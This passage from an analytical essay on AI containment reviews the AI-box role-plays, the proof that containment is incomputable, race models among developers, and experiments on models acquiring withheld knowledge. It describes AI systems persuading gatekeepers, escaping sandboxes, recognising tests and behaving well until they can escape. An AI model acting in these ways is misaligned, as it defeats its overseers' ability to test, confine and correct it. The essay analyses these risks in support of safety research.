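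In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge argued that human judgement would fail to keep an AI confined. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. The story illustrates premise 6 vividly, but Vinge assumes that the masters follow the advice and that the prisoner understands them well enough to predict what they will do with it.

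Yudkowsky tried to test the human part of the barrier with role-plays. He played a confined AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who could talk to him only by text chat. The gatekeeper let him out in three of five games, according to Fox, who adds that another experimenter, Corwin, obtained similar results on a larger scale. This is weak evidence about AI. There were only five games, Yudkowsky played the AI in all of them, and the outcomes don't show why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape if they did. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, or give the person who talks to the system no power to release it, but a future AI might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games are still some evidence against the claim that words alone could never persuade a gatekeeper.

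### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) treat containment as a problem in the theory of computation, setting aside human gatekeepers and physical isolation. Their proof builds on the halting problem.

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without a limit. The halting problem is to tell, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

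Suppose somebody had such a procedure, H. They could then write a program, C, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H's answer is "halts", C runs forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", C halts. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about C. Therefore, no procedure can be right about every program.

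Alfonseca and colleagues then define a harm function. Harm(P, W) is true if running the program P on the input W, a description of the state of the world, harms people, and false otherwise. A second function, Control(P, W), blocks the run if Harm is true and allows it if Harm is false. They assume the best case, in which somebody has already defined harm precisely.

To connect harm with halting, they take any program T and any input I and construct a program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

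1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. The second step happens only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. If we could compute Harm for every program and input, we could apply it to HaltHarm to determine whether T halts on I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

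"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves that the harming problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes with the right answer. The paper's containment procedure, Control, depends on its test for harm, Harm, so the paper concludes that containment is incomputable. This conclusion also assumes that a superintelligent system can run any program a general-purpose computer can run and that it has at least one harmful action available.

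Intelligence plays almost no part in the argument, since an ordinary laptop can also run any program, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. People run billions of programs without a proof that opening an app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and they are right not to worry. The researchers doubt whether the same practical confidence could extend to a superintelligence, because learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to predict. That doubt may well be justified, but it is a judgement about AI and doesn't follow from the theorem.

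### What the proof leaves open

How hard it is to verify that a program is safe depends on the program. Suppose the only harm to prevent is opening a dam's floodgate. Program A reads and displays the water level, and contains no instruction that operates the gate. An engineer can read its few lines and be certain it is safe for every possible water level. Program B tests whole numbers one after another for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in arithmetic, and opens the gate if it finds one. To find out whether B is safe, the engineer would have to prove or disprove the conjecture.

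The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, including all programs like B, but the engineer can still be right about A. Fox stresses the same distinction in discussing Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result that Alfonseca and colleagues also use. Rice's theorem shows that, for any question about what programs compute, no procedure can give the right answer for every program unless that answer is the same for all of them. Somebody may still be able to answer the question for a particular program.

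The engineer could also use a cautious checker that tries for an hour to prove that a program never opens the gate, approves the program if it succeeds and rejects it if it fails. This checker always finishes and never approves a dangerous program. It approves A and rejects B, and if the conjecture is true, B was harmless. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the control strategy blocks harmful actions and allows all others. The cautious checker meets only the first condition. A checker that rejected every program would also meet it, but the engineer could then run nothing.

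A third possibility is to build programs in a form that can be checked. If B stops after the first million numbers, the engineer can disconnect the gate, run B to the end and see what it does. An engineer can always find out whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps, although the check may take as long as the run itself. Alternatively, the engineer can put a lock on the gate that no command from the computer can open. B is then safe even if nobody understands it. A box is attractive because its designers have to verify only the box, which they built, and can ignore what the program inside computes. This advantage shrinks once people read the program's outputs and act on them, because safety then also depends on their judgement.

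Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove some programs correct, for instance in train scheduling. But they argue that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This argument matters more in practice than the theorem does, because a current model's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned parameters that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program's code. However, it doesn't establish that the present limits of verification are fixed, or that how much usefulness a system loses when it is restricted is fixed.

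Their own example of the difficulty now supports the other side. A busy beaver is a program that prints the most marks before stopping, among programs of its size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, the best known candidate with five internal states took 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show that about 40 rivals of the same size run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of those cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the candidate was a busy beaver. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved this part of it by working through the particular cases. That may never be possible for programs with a few more states.

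Fox objects that Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not to how it computes it. One program might write a dangerous secret into its memory, where anyone watching could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Another might give the same answers without ever writing the secret down. Only the second is contained, in Fox's view, so Rice's theorem can't settle whether containment is decidable. He grants that containment is undecidable under Alfonseca and colleagues' narrower definition, and he suspects that it is also undecidable under his own. The halting argument does seem to work under his definition, because a program that runs T and then leaks a secret is contained only if T never halts. If so, his objection rules out one way of proving undecidability but doesn't refute the result.

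### Is imperfect containment worth having?

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, including containment. Yampolskiy thinks the best they can hope for is safer AI, which isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake because "there is no such thing as partial safety". Much of his case concerns the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the AI control problem can be solved.

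Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, because a solution for it would also cover easier cases. This is a sensible way to look for a solution but is less suited to showing that none exists, since easier systems may be controllable even if the hardest one is not. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between, including the systems that developers have to contain first, for later work.

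*The AGI Containment Problem*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote four years earlier, is more hopeful. It describes the existing proposals as too burdensome for projects that face competition, but argues that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. If researchers develop these measures early, developers can fit them into their normal work and test them without having to get everything right the first time. When a weak system gets through a barrier, developers can find the fault while the consequences are small. Several AI agents left their test environments in 2026, and each incident gives developers a fault to repair.

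The two positions are closer than they look. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limits on what a system can do are, at best, temporary measures, and people who favour containment mostly want it to gain time. The two sides still disagree about how much a temporary measure is worth, which depends on how often it fails. If each new system has a one-in-ten chance of getting past a barrier, the barrier will more likely than not have failed at least once by the seventh system. If the chance is one in a hundred, that point comes at the 69th. "No partial safety" is true of the final outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the difference between seven systems and 69 could give researchers the time they need to find out how to give AI safe aims.

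A weak barrier can also do harm if managers trust it too much, because they may then build a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. The time gained by confining a system is useful only if somebody uses it. A laboratory that confines a system for a year and then releases it unexamined has only postponed the danger.

### How self-improvement changes the problem

The calculation above assumes a barrier is equally strong against every system. Under RSI it would not be, because developers would test the barrier on one generation and then rely on it to hold the next, more capable one. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 1% and doubles with each generation. The barrier will then more likely than not have failed by the sixth generation instead of the 69th. Nobody knows how fast the chance would rise, and a developer that repaired each fault it found could slow the rise or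 reverse it for a while.

A successful containment test can also mislead. If generation four stayed inside, it may have been unable to get out, or it may never have tried. A misaligned system that recognised the test would have a reason to behave well until it had a better chance of escaping. A long record of good behaviour in confinement is therefore stronger evidence about a system too weak to understand its situation than about one that understands it well.

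Some barriers should hold up better than others as an AI system becomes more capable. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute what no computer can compute. Removing a network cable therefore stops every generation of the system from sending messages through it. A sandbox is more vulnerable because it depends partly on its remaining bugs going undiscovered, and a more capable system is better at finding them. The people who read the system's outputs are also vulnerable, and a developer can't fix their weaknesses the way it fixes software.

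Verification faces a similar problem, since a proof about one program doesn't carry over to a successor with different code. A developer could accept only successors that the same cautious checker approves. The guarantee would then cover each new generation, but the developer would have to give up every improvement the checker rejected, and a checker that worked only on simple programs would reject all of today's large models. The developer could ask its AI to write a better checker, but it would then need grounds for trusting that AI. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that computability theory limits how far people can use one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every possible program. An AI-written proof about a particular system could still be very useful if people or a simple, trusted program could check it.

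If a system improves itself while confined, the operators will release a different system from the one they examined. They can prevent this by keeping the system's parameters fixed during the test. They would then have to retest the barrier before each new generation started work, in addition to the three months that the reviewers in the earlier example needed.

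## Game theory: why one developer's restraint may not be enough

If the competition claim is right, a careful developer's reviews and containment tests may achieve little, because another developer can skip them.

### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Suppose that n developers could each build a dangerous system, and that each independently goes ahead with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

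1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of building the system, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. If one of the five rules out building it, the chance falls only from 41% to 34%.

Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research, answer to some of the same governments and watch one another. When their decisions tend to match, the formula overstates the danger. Suppose that half the time something they all face, such as a frightening accident or a new law, stops all five, and that otherwise each independently goes ahead with probability 0.2. Each developer's overall probability is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is 34% instead of 41%. If all five always made the same choice, it would be 10%.

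One developer's decision to abstain can also change what the others do. If it reassures the remaining four, and each one's probability of going ahead falls to 0.05, the chance that at least one does so drops to 19%. But if abstaining leaves more customers and staff for the others to compete for, and each one's probability rises above about 0.123, the chance is higher than before anyone abstained. Which response is more common can be learned only from how developers have behaved.

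### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer that goes ahead need not be greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who care only about the common good but have to estimate whether a project would serve it. Some estimates are too high and others too low. If any one actor can carry out the project alone, whether it goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

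In their example, the project's true value is −1, so nobody should carry it out, and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor mistakes the project for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

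Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for the actors to pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although people who have seen the same facts often still disagree. The second is for actors that can't consult each other. Each should consider what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged against it, and act only if its own estimate exceeds a higher threshold. In a version of the example where good and bad projects are equally common and the true value varies as much as the errors do, the best threshold is zero for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

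The remaining remedy is for members to accept the group's decision, even if some still think it is wrong. They can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote or do what they think a majority would have chosen. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

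Both laws and votes have weaknesses when applied to AI. National laws can shift the problem from developers to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it. A vote among those able to act, such as frontier developers, would be biased towards going ahead, because it excludes anyone who thought the technology too dangerous and so never developed the ability to build it.

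Critics reply that the world has benefited greatly from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this argument. Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had first imagined a vote among colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, but answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. The historical record is also a poor guide to an irreparable mistake of the kind premise 9 describes.

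### Trading safety for speed

Developers also want to be the first to build powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this race between teams. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

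In one model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater risk that its own victory ends in disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, where μ measures how much ability matters relative to cutting safety in deciding who wins. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

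The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.5, meaning that the best possible team's lead over the worst is 1.5 times what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own only | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

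More teams and more enmity both raise the risk throughout the table. However, more teams can lower the risk when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know how far ahead or behind they are. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team without that knowledge has to choose one safety level for every possibility. In their model, however, each team chooses only once and cannot decline to race.

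### Whether to start at all

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes two players, either companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). He leaves open how much of the work people would still do. A player who starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, and the other player gains nothing from that process. Each process also causes expected damage d, which both players suffer equally.

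If the damages add up, two processes do 2d of damage to each player. At the other extreme, the second process adds no damage, so each player still suffers d. The table shows one player's payoff.

| What happens | Damages add up, d = 1/4 | Damages add up, d = 3/4 | Damages add up, d = 3/2 | Damages don't add up, d = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this player starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
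| Only the other starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When damages add up, the outcome depends on d. If d is 1/4, both players start and both gain. If d is 3/4, each player still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up with −0.5, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If d is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither should start.

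If RSI either always ended in ruin or never did, and nobody knew which, the damages from both players starting it would not add up. With d at 3/2, each player should then hold back if the other does, and start if the other starts. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a building that may be extremely flammable. If it is, candles in either flat will burn down both. Someone living there alone would never light one, but if the neighbour lights candles anyway, sitting in the dark won't save the building. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into this situation by habit, if they had always lit small candles without harm and the shops then began to sell only large ones.

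He thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. To cover the cases in between, let the total damage when both players start be d(1 + s), where s runs from 0, if a second process adds nothing, to 1, if it adds its full damage. When the other player holds back, starting pays if d is below 1. When the other player starts, joining in pays if 1 − d(1 + s) is greater than −d, which means that d is below 1/s. Both players starting is worse than neither starting if d is above 1/(1 + s). This gives four ranges:

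- Below 1/(1 + s), both start and both gain.
- Between 1/(1 + s) and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Between 1 and 1/s, they face a Stag Hunt.
- Above 1/s, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

At s = 0.5, for example, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between 0.67 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when d is between 1 and 2. As s approaches 0, the Prisoner's Dilemma range disappears and the Stag Hunt range grows without limit.

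The size of s depends on why RSI would go wrong. Suppose each process fails with probability q, independently of the other, and a second disaster does no further harm. The chance of at least one failure is then q(2 − q), which makes s equal to 1 − q. If q is 10%, s is 0.9, and the Stag Hunt covers only the range from d = 1 to 1.11. If both developers use similar methods and would make the same mistakes, s is much lower. It is also low for anyone who thinks RSI would almost certainly end in disaster, so they shouldn't describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

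### Assurance or enforcement

In a Stag Hunt, a player who is confident enough that the other will hold back has no reason to start. If damages don't add together, the required probability is at least 1/d, which is 67% at d = 3/2 and 10% at d = 10. Players therefore need less confidence when the danger is greater, but that confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals are each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 66%, just short of the 67% needed at d = 3/2.

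In a Prisoner's Dilemma, assurance that the other player will hold back does not help. At d = 3/4, a player who is certain of this still gains 0.25 by starting, so the players need enforcement that removes the gain. When damages add up, any inescapable penalty worth more than a quarter of the benefit of RSI would be enough.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models a race with a single winner. This model also changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt as the risk of disaster rises. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at a 10% chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the change comes at 1%. Making it worse to lose the race doesn't move this threshold, but it does raise the assurance that each side needs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race to superintelligence a trust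 dilemma. They argue that the case for an American race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and that these same assumptions imply a high risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

A Stag Hunt can still end with every developer racing, because mutual racing is also stable. *Racing to Ruin (2026)*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, finds that when disaster is likely enough relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

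Disagreement about the danger makes assurance harder. If one player thinks d is 1/4 and the other thinks it is 3/2, the first will start whatever the second does. The second knows this, and the first cannot honestly assure it otherwise. The unilateralist's curse makes such disagreements more likely as the number of developers grows, and an agreement that relies on assurance alone has to satisfy the most optimistic developer.

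### Does one failure harm everyone?

All these models assume that a disaster would affect careful developers as well as careless ones. This supports the claim that one developer's restraint may not be enough, but it also gives competitors a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race between countries to include cumulative catastrophic risks and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

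Many of the harms AI could do are smaller and add up. If five companies each sell a model that helps fraudsters, and one withdraws its model, some fraudsters will switch to another company's, but others may find the substitutes worse or more expensive. The withdrawal then prevents some harm even though the other four companies keep selling their models. The argument that it only takes one developer to cause harm is therefore a poor reason for a company to tolerate ordinary harms from its own product.

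### Do laggards catch up?

If the leading developer stops, the danger returns only when another developer reaches the same point. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

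At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. If safety research isn't too far behind, the leader eventually slows down, the follower catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety research. At intermediate risk, either pattern can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader that lets its rival catch up, and expects the race to resume afterwards, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore keep racing, even though waiting would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%.

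This model assumes, rather than shows, that the follower catches up. In the model, the follower can go as fast as the leader, and neither learns from the other's work. A real follower might catch up faster by copying published methods. But it might also depend on the leader to show which methods work, in which case a leader that stopped would slow down everyone behind it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can undermine restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Pacing may therefore break down when the delay is long, although at high enough risk it can survive any delay. This result appears to differ from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A firm that knows its rival is close is tempted to cut corners, but the threat that the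 rival will notice and retaliate discourages it.

A developer that falls behind also has more reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports that falling behind drove players towards unsafe work in an experimental game. In every round, unsafe work earned more points than safe work, whatever the other player did. Two players who always worked safely could expect 59 points each, while two who always worked unsafely could expect 68 each before accounting for the risk they built up. Once that risk passed about 13%, both would have done better by working safely.

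*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause and take every precaution. In one winner-takes-all case with evenly matched countries, a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country would pause even if the other raced.

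When one country is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. For a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both countries did the same thing, their formulas produce this outcome when catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is under 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

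This result depends on what "pause" means. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to extreme caution than to stopping. If the frontrunner stopped and the laggard finished, the risk would be 15% again. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats the race as a single choice that ends with the first winner.

### The case for staying in front

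Some people accept the competition claim and conclude that careful developers should race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one advocate, Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." A careful developer in front can spend its lead on safety work and may be able to use its systems to defend everyone against a careless rival's, while a developer that has dropped out can do neither.

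Suppose there are two developers, a careful one whose system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one whose system has a 40% chance. If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 40%. Suppose instead that it stays in and has an even chance of finishing first. If the first system that works safely can prevent any later disaster, the risk falls to 25%. This is a strong argument for the careful developer to stay in the race.

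But the advantage is easily lost. If competition makes both developers rush, and each system becomes 50% more dangerous, the risk is 37.5%, only slightly lower than if the careful developer had dropped out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object on these grounds in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing involves giving up some safety and makes opponents more likely to race too.

The advantage also depends on defence. If the careful developer's system can't stop the careless one's, both systems may fail, and the risk is 46% even without rushing. Staying in the race is then worse than dropping out. The LessWrong essay assumes that the first superintelligent AI could defeat or prevent any later one. Its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could still cause disaster, each side would do best to pause, whatever the other did, if the risk were high enough. Advocates of staying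 in front therefore need to show that a safe system could protect people from an unsafe one, and that its developer would be able and willing to use it that way.

A lead also helps only if the developer uses the extra time to check its systems. Suppose the careful developer is 12 months ahead and reviews each new system for three months, while its rival works at the same pace but skips reviews. After four reviews, the lead is gone. The developer then has to either drop the reviews and take the same risks as its rival, or keep them and fall behind. It could decide which to do before the race begins, but the rival has no reason to slow down unless it believes that both of them will.

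Every developer that considers itself the most careful can use the same argument for racing. If five developers each believe they are safer than the other four, at least four of them are wrong, but all five have a reason to race.

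## Experiments on what AI systems learn without being taught

Premise 4 of the containment claim is that capable systems acquire knowledge and abilities that nobody set out to teach them. This is loosely true of almost everything a language model learns from internet text. Experiments can test a stricter version by checking whether a system still acquires a fact, skill or disposition that its developers deliberately withheld. The system might infer it from hints in its training data, discover it by trial and error, read it while working on a task, or pick it up from another model.

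### Piecing together a missing fact

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a well-known city and one of five hidden cities, which had labels such as "City 50337". Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, and the well-known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there. City 50337 was Paris, and across ten training runs the model consistently beat the baseline on such questions without writing out any reasoning.

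The models could also state how biased a coin was after training on single flips, and write out a mathematical function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. But GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models have to learn complex structures.

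So a developer can delete every explicit statement of a fact from the training data and still produce a model that has learned it. But the inference in this experiment was easy, because the model was trained on thousands of consistent examples about each place and had already learned where Paris is. Hints about a dangerous laboratory procedure would be spread thinly across unrelated documents, and the model would have to assemble many steps rather than recognise one familiar answer.

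Models can also infer things about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models described behaviour they had learned in fine-tuning, although the training data contained only examples of it.

### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about biology that could bear on weapons. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

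The filtered models performed at chance level on one test of the missing subject and no worse than the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the containment claim. The models did not reconstruct the subject from whatever hints remained in the other text. But they were small and far less capable than commercial models, and the tests were multiple-choice. A more capable model might infer more from the same hints.

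The evidence on model size is encouraging so far. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Across a hundredfold range of scale, they found that filtering was more effective for larger models. For the largest, it caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, which means roughly that these models were as good at medical text as unfiltered ones trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

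A handicap of that size might not last under rapid self-improvement. A factor of 7,000 is almost 13 doublings. In the worked growth example, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. If every doubling took that long, a filtered model would match today's unfiltered one on the missing subject after almost five years. If each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, it would take about 18 months. Both estimates depend on better software helping with the missing subject as much as with any other, and on the filters not improving.

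Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text published before 1931, but it still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. It is also hard to check whether this has happened. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that a model may answer a question about an early event correctly because it has seen a modern account of it. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is harder than filtering by date, because danger is a much less clear criterion.

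Telling a trained model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute for filtering its training data. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a current model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably do so.

### Information the system meets while working

A model that has not learned a fact may still be able to use it if the fact is supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Search tools would have a similar effect if the missing information were online.

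The researchers reduced this ability with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination resisted all of them. O'Brien and colleagues also note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This is less reassuring about a misaligned system than about human misuse, because the system could look up whatever its developers had withheld. Removing the search tool would prevent this but, like every form of isolation, would make the system less useful.

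Skills are harder to learn this way than facts. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, could write programs in Python. They gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

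The change suggests some understanding of what it means to reverse an operation, but it falls far short of programming. Models with the same design but modern training data did far better. So for models of this size, withholding a subject from the training data removed nearly all of the skill, even when the models were shown examples.

### Trial and error

An AI system can learn through practice, without a teacher or a text. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero, which began as a language model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek then trained it by trial and feedback, with no human demonstrations of reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that simple rules rewarded correct answers, working code and the required format.

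The model's results kept improving during this training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the model also began to go back over its own reasoning and try alternative approaches. No rule rewarded these habits directly. They presumably spread because they led to correct answers more often. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of demonstrations when training the finished product, R1.

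R1-Zero is a less pure case than AlphaZero because the text it first learned to predict must have included many examples of people checking their work, and the rewards may have strengthened habits that were already there. The experiment therefore shows that developers can get sophisticated reasoning without demonstrating it, but not that trial and error would produce it in a model whose training text contained no examples of it.

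Learning by trial and feedback depends on quick checks, and biology offers few of them, so filtering biology from a model's training data closes off most of the ways to learn it. Computer security does offer quick checks, so a model could still learn it by trial and feedback after such filtering. This makes computer security among the hardest skills to withhold from a confined system, and it is the skill the system would most need to escape.

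Training by trial and feedback can also produce evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test as a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The measure relies on the model's written reasoning, so it misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Part of the rise could also come from a growing habit of commenting on the situation. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from containment tests, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave outside it.

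### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Developers can prepare for an untaught ability if they can predict it, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that they often can't. The paper listed abilities that larger models had and small ones lacked, and said these could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests.

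Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the whole answer is right 0.1% of the time. At 80% it is right 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. As the model improves, a test that counts only complete answers shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump, while a test that counts correct digits shows steady progress.

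Allowing many attempts also makes weak abilities easier to detect. The model that is right 0.1% of the time would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 9% of the time. Levine and colleagues scored their Python test this way and found that models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily as they grew larger.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument makes sudden abilities seem less mysterious, but such abilities can still be dangerous. A break-in that takes ten steps succeeds only if all ten work, so the danger can rise as abruptly as the score for complete answers. Better measurement can warn developers only if they know which abilities to measure, and premise 4 is that they can't list them all in advance.

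### Dispositions that nobody intended

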